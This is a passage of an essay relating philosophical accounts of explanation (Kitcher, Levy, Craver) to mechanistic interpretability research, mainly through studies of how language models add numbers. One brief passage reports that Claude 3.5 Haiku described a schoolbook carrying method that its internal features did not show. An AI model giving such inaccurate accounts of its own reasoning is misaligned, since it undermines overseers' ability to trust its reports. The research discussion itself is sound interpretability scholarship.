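This reasoning applies to flies as well as people, and to smell as well as vision. But it describes a different kind of cause from the one in a feed-forward loop. Delayed inhibition in the loop ends each pulse, whereas the energy that signalling uses explains why evolution favoured one arrangement over another.

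### Kitcher's argument patterns

Other philosophers had already linked explanation to covering many phenomena with few patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* groups two such accounts, by Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, as "unificationist" models. Kitcher presented his account in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and returned to it in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989).

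Kitcher was trying to repair an older theory by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, which says that scientists explain an event by deducing a description of it from premises that include at least one law of nature. As Kitcher recounts, some such deductions explain nothing. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the sun's position and the laws of light, and this explains the shadow. But one can also deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, and nobody thinks that the shadow explains why the pole is that tall. In another case, a magician casts a spell on some table salt. All salt under this spell dissolves in water, so one can deduce that the sample will dissolve, but the spell isn't why it dissolves.

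Kitcher's solution is to judge a deduction by the whole collection it belongs to. An argument pattern is a template made up of a series of sentences with blanks, rules for filling them in, and a description of how the sentences follow from one another. A Newtonian pattern might start with an object's mass and the forces on it, work out its acceleration, and end with its path. The same pattern works for cannonballs, pendulums and planets. Kitcher holds that a deduction is explanatory if it belongs to the collection that best unifies what we accept, by deriving many conclusions from few patterns. The patterns must also be restrictive. "P, therefore P" would derive every truth, but it doesn't count because any sentence can fill the blank.

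This handles the enchanted salt, because an ordinary account of dissolving already covers it. It also answers the flagpole problem. We can explain a pole's height by how somebody made it, and that pattern also works for objects in the dark. Deducing heights from shadows would add another pattern but no new conclusions.

This answer depends on counting patterns, which does not always single out the causal explanation. In classical mechanics, one can calculate where the planets are today from where they were last year, or from where they will be next year. Both patterns are equally demanding and cover every planet, but only the earlier positions cause the present ones. Critics conclude that Kitcher's account counts some non-causal derivations as explanations. Kitcher thinks they have the order wrong, because he takes our notion of cause to depend on which explanations unify best.

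Levy sides with the critics on this. He starts from a causal conception of explanation, so an explanation must cite causes before its similarity to others matters. A flagpole's shadow does not cause its height, so deducing the height from the shadow does not explain it, however well the deduction fits a pattern. For Levy, different explanations are unified by sharing a *causal structure*, not just a form of argument.

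Levy's demand for causes excludes bad explanations, but it does not determine which of the remaining patterns are worth having. Bartelborth (2002), in *Explanatory unification*, objects that calling a pattern causal often fails to determine how much it explains. He thinks its capacity to systematise phenomena and its empirical content matter more. "One thing inhibits another" describes a causal pattern that recurs throughout the brain, but we learn almost nothing about any particular case from it. Levy therefore also needs something like Kitcher's demand for stringent patterns.

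### When two explanations count as the same

To count patterns, we need to know when two explanations use the same one, and Levy leaves this question open. Any two explanations look alike if we describe them vaguely enough, so the answer depends on how much detail we require them to share. Suppose we keep the wiring of the feed-forward loop from the earlier example, but let Y excite Z, and have Z turn on only if both X and Y were on one step before. Z then stays off unless a signal from X lasts at least three steps. The two loops share a pattern if we count by wiring, but not if we count by behaviour.

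One could compare the effects of interventions. On this proposal, the loops in the cortex and in the bacterium share a pattern because removing Y would turn the pulse into a lasting response in both. Removing Y from the other loop would leave Z permanently off. The proposal is close to the idea behind causal abstraction and suits Levy's causal starting point, but researchers would still have to decide how many interventions must match and how closely.

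Sparseness is a harder case. Suppose that language models also represent information with few active features at a time. Energy could not be the reason, because a standard MLP block takes the same amount of calculation whether its neurons are active or not. The likelier reason is that features in superposition interfere with one another less when few of them are active. A brain and a language model would then have similar codes for different reasons, and on Levy's view that is not yet a shared explanation. (Researchers also cannot show that a model's code is sparse by training an SAE, since the training penalises SAEs for using many features.)

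Someone too keen on unification may impose an artificial structure on the world. Roland, in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, argues that Kitcher's response to this worry is inadequate. A partial safeguard is to measure how far a pattern extends. Van Bree (2023) proposes that neuroscientists estimate the scope of a neural mechanism from its effect sizes across many studies, and not by analysing concepts alone. If normalisation explained most of the variation in responses in the retina but very little in the motor cortex, the effect sizes would reveal the difference, even if the equation could be made to fit both.

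### Doubts about the patterns in the brain

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, questions whether canonical computations belong in mechanistic explanation. Different circuits can carry out the same computation by different biophysical means. For example, some might normalise by opening channels that make a cell harder to excite, and others by temporarily exhausting their synapses. She argues that examining these mechanisms therefore does little to explain why the computation is so common, and that it is better explained by how efficiently it encodes information. She compares such explanations to evolutionary and optimality explanations in biology, and thinks that explanations based on efficient coding do not fit the mechanistic framework.

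Chirimuuta's argument is a bigger problem for the mosaic view than for the flat one. If she is right, some of the best explanations in neuroscience are not about how parts produce a phenomenon. Levy can accept that the details of channels and synapses vary, because he only needs a causal structure common to all the cases. He could say that in every case, raising the activity of the pool lowers the response of each neuron in it. But Chirimuuta would reply that this describes what normalisation does and leaves out why it recurs. If it recurs because it is efficient, Levy would have to show how his causal account of explanation covers that.

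Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues criticised the use of network motifs in 2004, arguing that a pattern can be more common than chance for reasons unrelated to its function. They built an artificial network in which nearby units were more likely to connect, and motifs like those of *C. elegans* appeared even though the network had no function. A network with randomly shuffled connections is therefore the wrong comparison if real neurons mostly connect to their neighbours. In 2006, Piers Ingram and colleagues showed that a motif with two inputs and two outputs could behave in many ways depending on the strengths of its connections. Counting motifs therefore identifies candidates, but researchers still have to find out what each one does.

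The most ambitious hope was that one circuit would explain the whole cerebral cortex. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) reviewed the hypothesis that the cortex repeats a single "canonical" circuit. They found that nearly four decades after the hypothesis was proposed, there was still no consensus that such a circuit exists, in either anatomy or function. They also found little evidence that such a uniform architecture could account for the variety of things the cortex does.

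As evidence against a canonical circuit, Marcus and colleagues noted that deep learning, which also uses uniform designs, had made little progress on language and reasoning. This point no longer holds, because transformers repeat the same kind of layer and now handle both. But their success gives only limited support to a canonical circuit. The layers share a design but not weights, so two attention heads with identical architecture can do entirely different things after training.

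None of this refutes Levy, who needs several recurring patterns, not a single master circuit. He also argues conditionally that neuroscientists would achieve a better kind of unity if they found such patterns, and that recent work makes this plausible. If the patterns turned out to be few or empty, his ideal would still make sense, but neuroscience would not meet it.

### Motifs in artificial networks

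Artificial networks have candidates of all three kinds, though it is often harder to tell whether their recurrence means anything. For instance, an attention head gives each position $j$ in the text a score $s_j$ and a weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

This is the equation for divisive normalisation with $D_k = e^{s_k}$, $\gamma = n = 1$ and $\sigma = 0$. It recurs in every head because engineers put it there, which is a real common cause but is not evidence of what networks learn. Similarly, the residual stream gives each component both direct and indirect routes to later ones, so nearly any three components in successive layers have the wiring of a feed-forward loop. Counting such loops in a transformer would be pointless without also looking at what the connections do.

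The motifs that *Zoom In* describes are more interesting because training produced them. In one motif, equivariance, a family of units detects the same thing in different orientations. Curve detectors are one such family, and units that detect fine texture on one side of a boundary and coarse texture on the other are another. The weights have the same symmetry. If ten curve detectors feed into ten detectors of more complex features, there are 100 connections to explain, but an ideal equivariant circuit needs only ten descriptions, one for each difference in angle. Real families are less regular, and some are missing units one would expect.

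Olah and colleagues call the motif behind InceptionV1's dog-head detector "union over cases". The pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other before a later unit responds to either. This motif has the causal structure Levy requires. Ablating the left-facing pathway should stop the network from recognising left-facing dogs but not others, whereas a network that combined the two views from the start would fail differently.

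Olah and colleagues also list superposition as a motif, but they identified their motifs by studying circuits closely, not by counting subgraphs as systems biologists do. The usual counting methods suit networks with few connections, while in many artificial networks almost every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. Without a count, it is hard to tell whether a motif is common or just easy to notice. Olah and colleagues expected research on motifs to go better once the field had a solid foundation of well-understood circuits, so they would have researchers work on individual mosaics before looking for shared patterns.

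### Unification as a virtue of explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, come closer than anyone else in interpretability to Levy's complaint. They draw up a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and use it to assess the field's methods. Simplicity and accuracy are on the list, and so are two related virtues that concern unity. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation $E$ predicts a set of observations together than it predicts them one at a time:

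$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_m \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Unification is the same quantity averaged over the observations that one might make.

Suppose that researchers ablate some heads and find that a model can no longer add or subtract. One explanation is that both tasks use the same heads. Under this explanation, each task had an even chance of failing before the experiment, and if either failed, both would. The probability of both failing was therefore ½, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities gives ¼. The ratio is 2, so the co-explanation is one bit (using logarithms to base 2). A rival explanation is that the two tasks use unrelated heads. Each task again had an even chance of failing, but the co-explanation is zero because the failures would be independent. The first explanation is riskier, since it would be refuted if only one task failed.

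Oddly, a law that predicted every result with certainty would also score zero, because the joint probability and the product would both be 1. The formula measures how an explanation ties uncertain observations together, which is only part of what Levy or Kitcher means by unity. It also leaves out causes, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be causal and mechanistic before they consider its other virtues. They put causes first, as Levy does, although they cite Kitcher and not Levy.

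Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that circuit research does poorly on co-explanation and unification. Most papers focus on one circuit, and an explanation gets no extra credit for using components that also appear in the explanation of a related task. SAEs do somewhat better on co-explanation because one dictionary of features has to account for all the activations in a layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and seem to help with many tasks, as an example of what they want more of.

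They also want interpretability to look for general laws. They suggest that listing every feature in a model may be like naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. A supporter of the mosaic view can agree that a list is not an explanation, since Craver also asks how the parts work together. But a full account of one ecosystem would still leave us knowing little about the next, and general laws would fill that gap.

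### General laws of training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) think that laws of this kind are already emerging. They foresee a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", that would start from first principles and predict measurable properties of training, representations and the finished weights. Like much of physics, it would mostly describe averages over many parts rather than individual parts.

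Their examples include neural scaling laws. Within one family of architectures, a network's error on new data falls as a power of its size and of the amount of training data and computation. These laws predict well, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why they hold or how to derive their exponents in realistic settings. Competing explanations appeal to the structure of data, superposition and other factors. On Levy's view, a regularity like this does not unify much until we know its cause, because the same curve could have different causes in different networks.

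Another example comes with more of a causal story. During training, each update moves the weights downhill on the loss, a measure of the network's error, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, $\eta$. Suppose there is only one weight, $w$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the loss curves. One update gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\lambda w = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w$$

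If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started. With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. Each step multiplies $w$ by $-0.5$ at a curvature of 15, so its size shrinks, and by $-1.5$ at a curvature of 25, so its size grows.

In experiments on three architectures, which used the whole dataset for each update, the curvature rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there, although one would expect training to fail once the curvature passed this limit. Theorists have since explained why. The loss of a real network is not a simple parabola, and overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the curvature again. This feedback is a recurrent explanatory pattern in Levy's sense, because it explains the behaviour of networks with different designs and involves no particular level of parts. But it does not explain how any of those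 networks classifies an image.

Simon and colleagues themselves expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They describe mechanistic interpretability as largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement, which they consider natural because it is hard to write down mathematically what makes an image show a dog. In their analogy, interpretability would be the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics its physics. Learning mechanics could show when features really are directions or when circuits are confined to a few components, and interpretability could supply phenomena for the theory to explain.

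This division of labour between two fields resembles the cooperation in a mosaic more than Levy's shared patterns. The analogy with physics and biology may even bring back the idea that sciences are stacked in levels, which both philosophers reject. An alternative that doesn't place one field above the other would be to look for laws about how circuits form, which both fields could use. Simon and colleagues encourage research in that direction, and compare the role of such a theory to that of evolution in biology.

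### Looking for what stays the same

Hu and colleagues offer a procedure that uses both views. They treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and suggest testing it against units of neighbouring sizes. If one neuron seems to carry out a calculation, researchers can check whether the rest of the population could do it without that neuron. If a pattern across the population seems responsible, they can check whether a few neurons would be enough. They then need to establish whether the network uses the information found in the chosen unit, what operation each part performs, and how the parts depend on one another.

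These steps help to fill in a mosaic. Hu and colleagues illustrate the last one with an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Neurons on both sides of the motor cortex were active throughout. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. The two sides therefore hold partly redundant copies of the plan, and one can restore the other, which researchers could not have learned just by showing that each side mattered.

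Hu and colleagues then ask researchers to vary the task, the model's size or the random starting point of its training, and to look for what stays the same. This is closer to Levy's project, but finding the same algorithm from different starting points shows only that it recurs across instances of one behaviour. Levy's patterns must also explain different behaviours.

Looking for what stays the same can also lead researchers to revise the parts they started with. Hu and colleagues cite work on SAEs trained several times from different random starting points. Individual features often changed between runs, but the subspaces they occupied (the sets of directions that groups of features span together) were reproducible. If the team that used an SAE to study "27 + 48 =" got this result, it would have reason to treat a subspace as the relevant part and would need to repeat its ablations on the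 whole subspace.

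## Case studies: one behaviour explained at several scales

Like the three imaginary teams that studied "27 + 48 =", several real groups have studied how language models add, at the level of attention heads, neurons and learned features. Their results are a good test of whether researchers can build a mosaic in practice. On Craver's view, the accounts form a mosaic only if findings about one part rule out some of the ways other parts could work.

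### The indirect object circuit

The best-known early case involves only attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes.

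Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the repetition less directly. Inhibition heads carry the result to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads called name movers less likely to take information from "John". The name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, for reasons that are less clear. Backup name movers do little until a researcher ablates the ordinary name movers, and then they take over part of the copying.

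Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A circuit is faithful if it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model, and theirs preserved 87% of the difference between the scores for the two names. It is complete if it includes everything that matters, so that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model has the same effect. It is minimal if removing any head makes a difference, at least when some of the others have already been removed. The results supported the circuit but also showed gaps in the explanation.

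The heads in this circuit constrain one another. If name movers copy whichever name they are not steered away from, something earlier must determine which name they don't copy. But the circuit explains the behaviour only at the level of attention heads. It doesn't show what the neurons are doing, or how the model represents the fact that "John" is a repeat.

### Addition by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models do arithmetic, first at the level of components and then of single neurons. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, and found similar results in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They first replaced the activations of attention heads and MLP blocks with activations from other problems. Only a few heads mattered, and each copied information from one number or from the operator to the last position. The MLP blocks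 in the middle and late layers then produced the answer.

This circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Faithfulness compares the score of the right answer with the highest score of any answer, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit alone solved 96% of the problems.

Nikankin and colleagues then found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in the layer, were enough for high faithfulness. They plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron was active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to whether a number was even, or to its last digit. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least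 one such pattern.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". No single rule gives the answer, but many weak rules favour it together. Suppose that three neurons respond to 36 + 59. One favours answers from 90 to 99, one favours answers that end in 5, and one favours odd answers because one number is even and the other is odd. If each adds one point, the candidates score as follows. (The neurons and points are invented.)

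| Candidate | From 90 to 99 | Ends in 5 | Odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 93 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 92 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best evidence for this account comes from ablating all the neurons that follow one rule. On problems that the rule covers, accuracy fell by an average of 29% from an initial 95%, and it fell less on problems that the rule doesn't cover. Other rules still favoured the right answer, so accuracy did not collapse. Ablating neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply.

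The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the right answer was weaker. The mistakes therefore don't seem to come from too few rules covering a problem.

### Addition by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how a model represents numbers. They studied GPT-J (80.5% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama3.1-8B (98.0%) on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

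They found that the activation for a number $a$ combines a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further out, with several circles. A number's position on a circle depends on its remainder after division by the circle's period $T$:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\,\big]^{\top}$$

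The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ maps the nine values into the model's activation space. A line and one circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the version with four circles a helix.

They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers first described in small networks trained on modular addition. To add two numbers, the algorithm turns each dial by the angle for the first number and then by the angle for the second. For 36 + 59, the dials end up as follows.

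| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total angle | What the dial shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

The other dials are useful even alongside the one with period 100, because neighbouring numbers on that dial are only 3.6° apart. On the dial with period 10 they are 36° apart, so the last digit can still be read correctly with much more noise.

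To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced an activation with one for the right number. At the best layer, the real activation raised the right answer's score by 8.34 points. An activation rebuilt from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for one rebuilt from the nine directions along which the activations vary most, and 3.09 for one rebuilt from a polynomial in $a$. A helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything.

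Kantamneni and Tegmark then assigned steps of the algorithm to components. In GPT-J, a few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. With all but about 1% of the neurons held at their average activation, the model still solved 80% of the problems. When they replaced the inputs of that 1% with fitted waves of the four periods, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

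Kantamneni and Tegmark showed where the helix for the sum appears, but the account lacks an important step, which is how the blocks make it. They suspect that the model uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but could not isolate that calculation. The helix also captured less of what the models use for some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, where the baseline of nine directions did better.

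### How researchers build an attribution graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They explained it in terms of learned features, relying on attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. They first train a cross-layer transcoder. This is a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of MLP blocks from the residual stream. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's block and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

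$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{k\to\ell}\, a_k$$

where $a_k$ holds the activations of the features at layer $k$ and $W_{k\to\ell}$ holds their learned contributions to layer $\ell$. Researchers train it in much the same way as an SAE. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks gives a "replacement model", whose parts are easier to interpret. It is a rough copy. In a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's favourite next token matched the original's on only half of a varied set of prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues left out easy prompts, on which the original was right with at least 80% confidence.)

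They therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error node equal to the difference between the MLP block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head takes information from, at their values in the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original only because they built it to do so, and it may compute that output in a different way.

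These corrections make direct influences simple to calculate. The effect of feature $s$ on the input of a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

so a feature with activation 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1.5. The full graph can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes, which typically shrinks the graph tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. They group similar features by hand and test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

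Error nodes have outputs but no inputs, so a graph can show that something unexplained affected the answer but not where it came from. In one garbled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Freezing attention leaves another gap. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. It leaves out the interesting part, which is how an attention head found the right earlier word.

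Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and they think even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Addition along parallel pathways

Addition was among the successes. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one pathway in Haiku for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. In the rough pathway, features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the precise pathway, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two pathways give 95.

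Features for combinations of inputs, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs something like them. The input to a neuron or transcoder feature is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, $f(x) + g(y)$, and the feature is active if this total passes a threshold, which we can set at zero. Suppose one tried to make a feature that is active only when the numbers add up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

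$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)]$$

If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must also be positive, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. It can first detect particular combinations, and a later feature can then respond to all those whose sum ends in 5, such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

Interventions mostly supported the two-pathway explanation. When the researchers reversed the activation of the features for "ends in 6", the precise pathway weakened, the rough one stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments therefore support the separation between the pathways better than they support any exact account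 of what happens when one fails.

When Haiku was asked how it got 95, its answer described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features active as before and no sign of that method.

### Where the accounts constrain one another

The work on arithmetic in GPT-J comes closest to a mosaic here. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both found that a few attention heads carry the numbers to the last position and that MLP blocks do most of the calculating. This agreement is useful but fairly weak evidence, because both groups used patching and looked at the same kinds of component.

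The helix constrains the neurons more tightly. If the model represents numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, then the neurons that use those numbers should respond in waves of the same periods, and in GPT-J the most important ones do. A neuron that detected multiples of 7 would have no circle to get that information from. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that removing the helix from a number's activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. So the neurons must get most of the information they need about the number from the helix, whatever rules they follow.

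Many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found would be easy to derive from a representation of numbers on a line and several circles. A neuron can respond to even numbers using the circle with period 2, and to numbers in a certain range using the line and the circle with period 100. The neurons would then carry out the Clock algorithm, and the bag of heuristics would be the same mechanism described at the level of individual neurons.

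The two groups themselves draw opposing conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use no robust algorithm and that periodic features are only part of the explanation, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models do use an algorithm. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. Finding the remainder after division by 10 and combining it with an estimate of size is an algorithm, even if hundreds of neurons each do a little of it. But part of the question is empirical. The fitted waves recovered about three quarters of the neurons' performance, so some of the rest could come from rules unrelated to the circles. One could check by taking each neuron that Nikankin and colleagues classified in GPT-J and trying to predict its rule from its connections to the helix.

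The argument about sums of 5 also constrains explanations in other studies, because it depends only on how neurons work. After the heads deliver the two helices, the input to a neuron in the next MLP block is again a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so the neuron cannot multiply $\cos a$ by $\cos b$ in one step. GPT-J must have some intermediate stage at the point where Kantamneni and Tegmark could no longer trace the computation. Features for combinations of digits, like those in Haiku, are one candidate. GPT-J may not use them, but they give researchers something definite to look for.

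The rest of the Haiku account does not constrain the others much. Ameisen and colleagues recognise rules like those of Nikankin and colleagues in their own features, and they see the rough and precise pathways as a low- and high-precision version of the Clock algorithm. But some of Haiku's important features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and waves of the four periods do not describe these features well. Perhaps the helix leaves something out in every model, or Haiku adds differently from GPT-J. Nobody can tell which without applying both methods to one model.

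There are reasons to expect real differences between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they suspect that its different kind of MLP block is responsible. Models also divide numbers into tokens differently. GPT-J has a single token for each number up to 361, while Gemma-2-9B has one for each digit, so it must also combine the digits. The prompts differed too, since Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions to improve accuracy, whereas Nikankin and colleagues gave only the arithmetic problem.

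Craver's example of a mosaic combines experiments on rats, mice and people, so evidence from different systems can contribute to one explanation. But mammals inherited the hippocampus from a common ancestor, which is a reason to expect it to work similarly in all of them. GPT-J and Haiku have at most a similar design and overlapping training data, and the universality claim concerns whether that is enough to expect similar mechanisms.

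### Carries and wrong answers

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, and tries to connect them by tracing multi-digit addition through the layers of one model, LLaMA-3-8B. It also cites work that found separate groups of neurons for each decimal place, which would explain why models often get a single digit wrong. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of mistakes in multiplication, describes similar evidence of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that represent a three-digit number as one token.

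Carrying is a good way to test the accounts against each other. In 36 + 59, the last digits add up to 15, so the tens digit has to go up by one. The pathways in Haiku could do this without representing a carry, since 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to the rough estimate of 92. If the estimate slipped to 89, the closest would be 85. *Close enough?* describes a more recent account of long additions, with numbers of about ten digits, that does include a hidden carry signal. In that account, noise sometimes pushes the signal across the boundary between two digits, which makes the answer off by one.

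A lost carry in 36 + 59 would also give 85, so this mistake alone cannot distinguish the two accounts, but the pattern of mistakes over many sums might. If the model uses a noisy carry signal, mistakes should cluster where the lower digits add up to something close to 10. If it combines a rough estimate of the answer's size with a last digit, they should cluster where that estimate is poor.

Baeumel (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, uses models' errors to help explain how they add. A model writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, so it has to anticipate any carry from the right. In sums of several numbers, the models in the study failed where looking one digit ahead was not enough. The same difficulty can arise with two numbers. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, which produces no carry on its own, but the units add up to 12, which raises the tens to 10 and the first digit from 3 to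 4. An intervention then revealed a pathway that detects carries from the next digit. The wrong answers and the pathway support each other, as findings in a mosaic should.

### Whether partial mechanisms are enough

The accounts of addition are all incomplete, and some critics think they will stay that way. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability researchers should likewise start with large-scale patterns.

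Their main argument is that any explanation short enough for people to understand must leave things out. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people need an explanation they can hold in their heads, perhaps a paragraph long. If so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, one could presumably have built a far smaller model. The omissions will tend to be unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that the field has a poor record. In one project, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

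The argument from compression is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model in a paragraph. It is weaker against the mosaic view, because each of Craver's mechanisms is for a particular phenomenon, and an account of two-digit addition can be much shorter than the model that contains it. The point about unusual cases still applies, however. The summary "many weak rules favour the right answer" is easy to remember but can't be used to predict which sums the model will get wrong. A list of 3,200 neurons might make that prediction possible, but nobody could remember it.

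Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that single components tell us less than their organisation does. Craver would agree about organisation, but a system that still works without a part may have been using that part before it was removed. Hu and colleagues describe how briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops it from singing at once, yet its song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are another reason to be careful about inferring what a part does from how well the system works without it.

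Two months before Hendrycks and Hiscott's article, Lindsey and colleagues explained why they work from the bottom up. Researchers who already have a hypothesis can often test it with simple tools, but they may never think of the right one. For example, it is not obvious that a language model would add by using a table of digit combinations alongside an estimate of size. Lindsey and colleagues regard top-down methods as complementary and concede a good deal to the critics, calling the model's "massive complexity" their most consistent finding.

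Addition also makes the choice between starting at the top and starting at the bottom look less stark. The helix is a pattern spread over many neurons, the kind that Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study. Kantamneni and Tegmark first found the helix and then worked down to heads and neurons. Hu and colleagues advise checking a proposed unit against larger and smaller ones, which also requires working in both directions.

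In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team proposed judging its methods by how much they help with specific safety problems, on tasks where researchers can measure progress. By this standard, a partial explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or fix something they otherwise could not. Some methods fail this standard. For example, Hendrycks and Hiscott report that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

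This does not settle whether explanations are unified, though it is a sensible way to choose projects. A method could reliably detect harmful requests without anyone knowing how the signal it uses relates to the rest of the model, and a perfect mosaic explanation of how a model adds 36 and 59 might be of no use for safety. Usefulness also depends on the task. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their methods would be only modest evidence that it was safe, since the methods could easily have missed a problem.

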